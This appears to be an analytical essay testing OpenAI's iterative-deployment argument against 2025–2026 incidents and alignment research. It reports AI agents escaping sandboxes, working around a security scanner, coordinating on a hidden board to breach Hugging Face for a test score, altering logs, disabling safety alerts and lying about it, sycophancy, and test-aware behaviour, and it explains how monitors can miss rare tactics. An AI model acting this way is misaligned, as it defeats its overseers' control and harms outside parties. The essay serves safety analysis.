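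Even the forecasters' meaning of "continuous" fits cybersecurity poorly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then beat the revised trend too. Over a year, an eight-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 and a 4.7-month one by about 5.9. AISI warns that time horizons don't precisely predict what a model can do. But *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, on the Romanian site CursDeGuvernare, reports that AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026 and progress still exceeded them.

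The models' behaviour changed too. AISI saw them form hypotheses, design experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its earlier simulations. This was a new ability, not a failure, so it doesn't prove that models' failures are unstable. But it is a reason to doubt that they are stable, because defenders who had prepared for the attacks that earlier models tried would have prepared for the wrong ones.

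Society had little time to adapt. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI describing "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". Haigh advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, and to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. AISI has found that models anyone can download lag the best ones by four to six months, so Haigh expects downloadable models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027. Developers cannot recall such models.

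### AI research on AI

All of these trends could steepen further if AI does more of the research that produces the next AI. In September 2026 OpenAI published figures on how much its researchers use AI agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that before June, OpenAI's agents had worked fewer hours in total than its human researchers. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and the heaviest users more than $7,000.

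*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 figure as days of research output, but the figure measures the time agents spend running. An agent that follows a useless idea for eight hours adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery in the same time. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human help. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. It hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but admitted that it didn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

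OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, reports that the success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. Part of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Agents still failed at more than half of all real tasks of two to four hours, which puts them far below METR's 27 hours. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

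The best outside evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's study of Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR had seen nothing that would clearly stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about that.

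Readers cannot check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index behind the estimate also measures tasks that are easy to check. Progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger than it was. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the speed-up.

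Zvi Mowshowitz takes the finding as strong support for a rapid feedback loop. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or obstacles could appear. He also points out that the acceleration is clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. If he is right, people who can study only the public models will underestimate how fast the trend is steepening.

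The writer Ramez Naam thinks, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. He calculates from company data that AI is 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. These tasks are 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on METR's measurements imply. He also says that the task length at 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

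Naam's finding is compatible with the rapid rise in OpenAI's success rates, because agents can improve from failing to a 50% success rate faster than they become dependable. This matters for a feedback loop because a person has to check the work of an agent that fails half the time, which limits how much the agent can speed up research.

Judgement is another weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved their models largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This is harder to do for a skill such as choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was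 good. The research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

An earlier METR experiment measured something closer to research. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed cost about $2,500 of human work. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already very good record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real improvement. Depending on the model, AI was a better investment than a person only up to a spending limit of between $0 and $3,300. Better models have come out since, so these results give reason to doubt that the loop was strong in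 early 2026 but are a weaker guide to its strength now.

The work that people still do matters more than these averages suggest. If AI made 50% of research instantaneous and left the rest at its old speed, research as a whole would go twice as fast. At 75% it would go four times as fast, at 90% ten times, and at 99% a hundred times. This explains how Anthropic's staff could report working up to 12 times faster, an estimate METR considered very weak evidence, while the company's progress only doubled. A twelvefold speed-up on 55% of the work would be enough to double the overall speed.

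The same calculation supports both sides. People who doubt a rapid loop can say that planning, judgement and checking will hold research back for as long as AI is bad at them, and that experiments will still need chips and time to run, as Barak argued. Those who expect one can say that a steady rise in the automated share would produce little acceleration for years and then a great deal, because most of the speed-up comes from automating the last tasks. The limit on computing power seems the more lasting obstacle, since the companies are working directly on automating the remaining human tasks. But nobody outside the companies has good data on how much limited computing power slows them down, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

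Iterative deployment would become less effective well before a runaway loop began. If the doubling time in the worked example halved once more, to 1.8 months, the developer would have 3.6 months between warning and danger. In that time it would release one new model, about three times as capable as the last, and it could not finish a four-month repair before the danger arrived.

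## Does deployment reveal dangerous failures while they are still small?

A developer can't fix a fault until somebody notices it. OpenAI's argument depends on the assumptions that people will notice faults while a model is in use and that a fault will do little harm the first time they encounter it. OpenAI has published enough about several of its own failures to test both assumptions.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

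Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an updated version of GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations in praise of hunger, ChatGPT wrote them.

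OpenAI's first account of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. It made several other changes at the same time, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made things worse because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

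So data from deployment, which was supposed to make the next version better, helped to cause this failure by rewarding the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly found nothing wrong. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release checks tested for it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

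The small-group trial was a limited deployment, and its results were misleading because people who approve of flattery will approve of a flattering model. A larger trial with the same measurements would only have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake.

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly, and the episode lasted roughly five days. The company watched early use for two days and could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when its metrics looked good.

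This is close to what OpenAI's argument predicts. People noticed the fault, the company could still withdraw the model, and the repair changed how it tested later models. OpenAI also learned that far more people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which made a familiar fault more dangerous. It could hardly have discovered this shift in a laboratory.

It is less clear that the harm was small. If the update led one weekly user in 100,000 to make a seriously bad decision, that would be about 5,000 people. The flattery was also easy to spot, whereas users would have much less reason to complain about a model that nudged their opinions slightly in one direction.

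### The long-running model inside OpenAI

The model that OpenAI described in July 2026 had far fewer users. Only OpenAI staff had access, under monitoring. The model kept trying when it met a restriction, which led to failures that earlier models had not produced because they usually stopped and went back to the user.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to OpenAI's internal chat, but the contest rules asked for a public submission, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to limit what it could reach, and then published the result. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it worked around the scanner, stating openly to the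 user and in its reasoning that it was doing so.

OpenAI doesn't date the pause that followed, but it had restored access several weeks before it published its account on 20 July. It reports that when it improved the model on tests built from the real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use. It also found that its models tended to forget instructions during very long tasks, and that training them to remember helped. This is good evidence for OpenAI's reading, because the company identified one general cause and treated it, rather than only blocking the particular routes the model had taken.

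A critic of the strategy can use the same facts as evidence against it. The model got out before anyone at OpenAI knew that it could. What it published was harmless, but OpenAI couldn't take it back. Although the company quickly closed the submission, six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. More dangerous information would have spread just as easily.

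Luck also helped keep the failures that remained after the repairs low in severity. One action the new safeguards missed was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI had also replayed only a small set of situations, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in them.

In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Mowshowitz lists this episode among months of escapes and other warnings that should have prepared OpenAI for something worse. The timing lends his criticism some support. In its 20 July account, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since restoring access. That same day, its staff concluded that models under test had probably broken into another company.

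### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) ran in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another.

The first signs came two months earlier. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a software service they all used. By late May agents had reached the internet, and a team at OpenAI had seen one do so and use the improvised message board. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a running ExploitGym evaluation and its message board, and the people on call advised that the run could continue. A week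 later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

Within a day or so agents were back on the internet and had built a new board. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

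Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it, but it did not know who. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected the two events the next day, eleven days after the agents had got out. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The agents did all this for a test score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Many agents had found a way to get the right answers by cheating. But they believed the scorer would check how they had got them, so they looked for information about the scorer that would help them deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI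 also found that similar cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded this cheating.

This failure was small in terms of the damage it did. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) describes the immediate consequences as limited but says the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". But OpenAI's safeguards did little to limit the harm. Wijk and colleagues say the attack declined sharply because many agents' runs ended and because it produced few useful results. The same access would have allowed much more harm if the agents had been seeking something more valuable than a score.

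The incident fits one half of the argument for iterative deployment well. Barak expected that a dangerous tendency would cause small, visible failures before it could do great damage, and this one did, in May and again in June. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that cybersecurity tests and expert assessments had also given people reason to expect the models' abilities.

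The other half, in which people respond to the small failure before the larger one arrives, did not happen. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Mowshowitz blames a total lack of oversight and thinks the model wasn't trying hard to hide from OpenAI. An employee quoted in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* gave a more sympathetic explanation, saying that models had broken out before, that the company always tried to fix the weakness, and that nobody could fix everything a creative AI might try. Both explanations are probably true. Staff could not have foreseen every route out, but they had seen the message board in May and traced an alert to it in June.

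Only OpenAI has examined why nothing came of those observations, although the whole strategy depends on responding to them. The outside researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found these limits more frightening than the attack.

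### Whether the new monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI already had software that reads its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. In October 2026 the company replayed the recorded activity with its improved monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI as believing that its staff would have had time to interrupt the agents.

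Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* points out that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check of it. OpenAI had also used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors' detection of the behaviour involved, so the replay may overstate how well they would have worked at the time. Even a timely alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. Staff received one on 27 June, found the cause, and let the run continue. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

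A real case from September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been closed. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused its frontier training. In July, the equivalent delay had been eleven days. The two cases differ in complexity, but this is the clearest example so far of OpenAI using what it learned from one failure to limit the next.

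Unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour are harder to catch. OpenAI's monitoring begins with lightweight filters that detect worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, and flagged material goes on to more careful review. OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of what the filters don't flag, because it is still finding out whether they detect new kinds of misbehaviour. If the filters missed some new tactic entirely, a single use of it would have a 5% chance of reaching the next reviewer, and there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 separate uses did. Random sampling is therefore a sensible way to find repeated misbehaviour, but it would probably miss something a model did only once. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems and found several weaknesses, according to РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*.

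Models can also interfere with the monitoring. On 3 October an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team during a coding task (Engadget, *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*). The agent cited an employee's instruction not to send messages about the task. Three days later a GPT-6 Astra agent removed the monitoring from a program it was moving, then falsely told the user it hadn't. The first agent may have read its instruction too literally, but the second agent's false statement is harder to excuse. OpenAI said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). Both models were already available to the public.

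### Models that suspect a test

Apart from that false statement, the models in these episodes did fairly little to deceive the people in charge of them. The Hugging Face agents wrote their plans in their reasoning. At least 20% of the ones Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained successful alterations, all small. But where the agents gave a reason for this, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than a human reader, and they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning.

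Critics of iterative deployment worry more about a model that behaves well because it suspects a test, or because it has not yet had an opportunity worth taking. Researchers call the first evaluation awareness. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

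A model that considers whether it is being tested hasn't necessarily concluded that it is, and it might have behaved the same way regardless, but testers can't easily tell. Suppose they run 1,000 trials and see no misbehaviour, but the model suspects a test in 96% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 40 trials provide evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Forty clean trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a misbehaviour rate of up to about 7%, compared with 0.3% if the model had suspected nothing in all 1,000.

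OpenAI's figures for its own models show a related effect, that behaviour depends heavily on the setting. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software it has in ChatGPT. This is good for ChatGPT's customers, but somebody who had watched the model only in ChatGPT would have badly underestimated what it does elsewhere.

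Deployment partly addresses evaluation awareness, because real use isn't a test. It helps catch careless models, but it does much less to expose a model that is waiting for a chance to win, since ordinary work almost never offers one. The table shows a made-up example. Someone begins 90% confident that a model is aligned, and splits the remaining 10% equally between a careless model, which misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks, and a patient one, which behaves perfectly until it can win. The model then completes 10,000 tasks without a fault.

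| Kind of model | Probability before | Probability after 10,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90% | 94.7% |
| Careless | 5% | Almost 0 |
| Patient | 5% | 5.3% |

The clean record nearly rules out a careless model. It makes a patient one slightly more likely than before, because a patient model would produce a clean record just as reliably as an aligned one. Another million clean tasks would not help distinguish the two. Barak would object to the starting figure because he thinks a patient and perfectly hidden AI is very improbable. A much lower starting figure would make the remaining risk much lower too, but he would have to justify it with something other than the record of good behaviour.

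Even when a model does attempt something dangerous, monitoring may miss it. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly defended sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of attempts, or about 16% of all runs. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of their attempts. AISI had switched off the model's usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that several of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

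### What caught misbehaviour still teaches

A developer can learn much more from a bad result than from a good one. A single break-in shows that a model has a tendency that even ten thousand clean tasks couldn't rule out, and the developer can use the records to find where it came from. The July investigation traced the attack to several ordinary causes: impossible tasks with no acceptable way to stop, training that had rewarded cheating, and a habit of cooperation that agents had probably picked up when OpenAI trained them to work in teams. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and trains them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. Neither these causes nor these fixes depend on the model having been a schemer.

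Tests can also catch such faults before release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because it was more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests. In July, AISI gave five leading models 475 hacking tests each, and all five models tried to cheat, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When AISI questioned them afterwards, the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time. The more capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that cheating depends mainly on how a developer trains a model. That is encouraging, because developers can change their training. It also means that they can't expect cheating to rise or fall steadily as models improve, as Barak supposed a dangerous tendency would.

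The Hugging Face records also bear on Barak's hope that with many copies running, at least one would reveal a hidden tendency. More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. A few refused, some argued about particular tactics, and some sabotaged a transfer of private data. The copies did differ, and their reasoning revealed the plan many times. But no monitor was reading what the agents wrote, so OpenAI learned of the attack from a security alert.

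OpenAI has since searched its old training records with better monitors and found rare, previously unknown cases of unauthorised communication between agents. Searches like this are one of the few ways to measure what the original monitoring missed, but they give only a minimum count because they can't detect misbehaviour that left no recognisable trace in the records.

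## Do lessons from assistants carry over to far more capable systems?

In almost every repair OpenAI has described, people could look at what the model had done and see that it was wrong. Flattery is easy to recognise, and so is a break-in once someone reads the records. If future systems do work that people can't check, some kinds of lessons from OpenAI's experience will remain more useful than others.

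| Kind of lesson | Example | Does it depend on people judging the system's output? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule of behaviour | Don't deceive the user | Writing the rule doesn't, but finding out whether a model follows it usually does |
| A training method | Rewarding answers that people prefer | Yes, directly |
| A way of measuring | Testing for sycophancy | Usually, unless the testers already have the right answer |
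| An organisation's habit | Trying a model on a few staff before release | Only indirectly |

A company's habits probably carry over best. A company that has learned to release models in stages can do the same with a model far more intelligent than its staff. But the staff will need trustworthy measurements to decide when to move to the next stage.

### Why approval becomes a worse guide

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A reward model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The training therefore rewards whatever evaluators approve of, which is the same as good work only while they can tell good work from bad.

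*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People couldn't reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted, whether it was safe to run, or whether the AI was answering questions about it honestly.

Training can start to reward bluffing when a model's work becomes harder to check. Suppose a model has failed at a task. If it admits this, it scores 0. If it submits something that only looks right, it scores +1 when the evaluator approves and −1 when the evaluator catches it. When the evaluator catches 90% of bluffs, bluffing scores −0.8 on average, so training discourages it. If the evaluator catches only 40%, the average rises to +0.2 and the same training encourages bluffing. The switch happens at 50%, so near that point a slight increase in the difficulty of checking is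 enough to cause it.

A heavier penalty helps for a while. With a penalty of −4 for a caught bluff, bluffing is the better strategy only if the evaluator catches fewer than 20% of bluffs. But no penalty deters bluffs that nobody catches, and a very heavy one would also teach the model to avoid honest work that evaluators might mistake for a bluff.

Developers can improve evaluation by giving evaluators AI-written critiques or by splitting a task into parts small enough to check. In its March 2025 document, OpenAI also proposed keeping the reward model strong relative to the model it trains. Nobody knows how well these methods will work on far more capable models. The alternative is to train a model on work that people can judge and hope that it behaves equally well on work they can't.

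### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns and colleagues on OpenAI's Superalignment team studied that hope without a superhuman model. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the future AI. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which showed the best it could do.

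Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the student's best possible score is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. A student that only copied its teacher would recover none of it.

A student model could plausibly do more than copy its teacher, because a model that can write complicated code probably already has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The teacher then only has to train the student to use that representation.

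The experiment used models from the GPT-4 family, and the computing power used to train the largest was about ten million times that used for the smallest. The results varied a lot by task:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with simple training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often about half for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
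| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Burns and colleagues did much better on the language questions when they added a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they differed from the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the recovered share rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method didn't work everywhere, and they presented it as a proof of concept.

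The worst result was on predicting people's preferences, the task that matters most for OpenAI's practice because it is what a reward model does. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple human-level supervision would not be enough to align superhuman models, and that doing so would take "qualitatively new techniques".

They also ran what was in effect a small test of the argument for gradual progress. They put two models of intermediate size between the weakest and the strongest, with each model teaching the next. In chess this clearly worked better than having the weakest model teach the strongest directly. In early trials it helped only a little with the language questions and not at all with predicting people's preferences. This is probably because the chess students did worse as the gap to the teacher widened, so smaller steps removed the difficulty, while on the other tasks the width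 of the gap wasn't the problem. Barak's long series of models, each a modest step from the last, would therefore help with some failures of supervision but not others.

The experiment was easier than the real problem in at least two ways. The large models were trained on a great deal of human writing, which included examples of human-level performance on these tasks, but no text shows superhuman performance in the same way. Their teachers' mistakes also seemed hard for the students to copy. Larger students copied fewer of them, which is encouraging, but a superhuman model will probably be able to predict human mistakes very well. It might learn to predict what an evaluator would say instead of giving its own best answer.

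### What followed the 2023 experiment

Later research explained some of the limits and got around others. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived mathematical bounds on the student's errors and traced the main limits to the teacher and the training objective. The teacher must be fairly accurate on new examples, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and the student must not train on the teacher's labels for too long. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) had the student learn how much weight to give each of several teachers. The student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without being told which one it was. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) had the student skip labels likely to do harm, but described existing methods as still far from recovering what strong models can do.

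The largest gain came from AI agents doing the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compares two people with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on this problem, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The people spent seven days tuning the best earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The Claude agents worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

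This is strong evidence that AI can speed up some alignment research, but weaker evidence that anyone can now supervise a stronger model. The agents could make unlimited submissions to a server that held the correct answers and returned a score. Nobody will have such a server for questions that only a superhuman model can answer.

The agents' methods also transferred unevenly. The best recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Another recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, and gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect the gain was small because they implemented the method poorly and tried only a simple version, and they may be right. So far, though, a method that succeeded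 on a small model has failed its one reported test on a large one, even though people could check the answers in both cases.

Some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, which it could do because people still understood what the agents were doing. It warns that this may not last, and that AIs doing research could produce an "alien science" that people can't verify.

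### Training models not to act covertly

Another kind of transfer is between situations within the same model. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports an experiment with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The two organisations looked for covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. OpenAI led the training and Apollo led the testing.

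OpenAI trained its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbade covert action and strategic deception, and required the models to report violations and to refuse, with an explanation, any task they couldn't do within the rules. OpenAI hoped that a model with reasons for being honest would apply them in situations the training hadn't covered, whereas one trained only with penalties might learn to avoid getting caught.

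To find out, the two organisations used 26 sets of tests containing more than 180 environments. The researchers who built these tests did not build the training environments.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in ordinary chat | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold in unfamiliar settings, which is good evidence that a principle can carry over further than a list of banned acts would. Some rare but serious failures remained. In conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, where a model might claim to have fixed code it hadn't fixed, deception fell by only about half. OpenAI measured the two reductions differently, so they aren't directly comparable, and the company didn't fully understand why the second was smaller.

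One possible reason is that the models sometimes recognised the tests. Covert actions became more common when the researchers edited a model's reasoning to remove thoughts about being tested, and rarer when they added such thoughts. The training also made the models more likely to think about being tested, and so did ordinary reinforcement learning aimed at making them more capable.

If the improvement came only from o3 getting better at spotting tests, and o3 always behaved well when it spotted one, it would have had to recognise at least 97% of them to get from 13% down to 0.4%. That seems unlikely for a 2025 model, so the training probably did make o3 more honest. This argument is much weaker for a model that suspects a test as often as Claude Mythos 5.2 does.

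The experiment shows a principle carrying over to new situations at one level of ability, where people could judge the results because they had built the situations themselves. Even with better tests, it wouldn't show that the principle would survive in a much more capable successor. OpenAI acknowledged that scheming gets more dangerous as models improve and that, from outside, a model that has stopped scheming looks the same as one that has learned to hide it. The researchers read the models' reasoning to tell the two apart.

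Two months after the promising experiment with specially trained versions of o3 and o4-mini, an OpenAI model in public use still misbehaved in familiar ways. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, tested in November 2025, sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks, or denied what it had done. Apollo judged it unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe by scheming. The finding doesn't refute the experiment, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max wasn't one of the specially trained models.

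### Pachocki on goals, values and generalisation

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, now describes this kind of transfer as the central difficulty. *An Alien Mind* distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to do what someone asks, including working out what they meant. Value alignment is whether it holds general principles and acts reasonably on them when its instructions conflict or when it meets something unfamiliar or hostile. Goal alignment has mattered most for products, but Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long run. He wants future AIs to keep human values whether or not they believe anyone is supervising them.

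Experience with assistants is mostly about goal alignment, because users notice when they don't get what they asked for. Users seldom put an assistant in a position where only its principles would restrain it.

Pachocki describes two ways of training for alignment and a weakness in each. Developers can have an AI grade a model's actions against a written set of rules and reward the good actions. This works very well on average, but it depends on how many situations the training covers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't try to manipulate people, but they ignored other limits they had learned in different settings. Developers can also build on the good conduct a model has picked up from human writing. But if they then train the model hard enough to reach very difficult goals, it can learn to twist its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

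He writes that "we do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization", and doubts that people will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Without such a theory, OpenAI can't predict which lessons will hold in the next model. It has to train the model and then examine it, so its methods for examining models are arguably more important than its methods for aligning them.

OpenAI's main method has been chain-of-thought monitoring, or reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki explains that this should work because a model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning if developers reward only its results and never grade the reasoning itself. OpenAI has tried to avoid grading the reasoning since its first reasoning model, and it hid the reasoning from ChatGPT users partly to avoid pressure to tidy it up.

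Of all the ways to measure alignment, this one depends least on people being able to judge the work. Someone who can't follow a million lines of code can still understand a sentence in which the model plans to fake a result. That makes it the most promising candidate to carry over to superhuman systems, and Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less. He gives three causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so some of the pressure they wanted to keep off the reasoning gets in.
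- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
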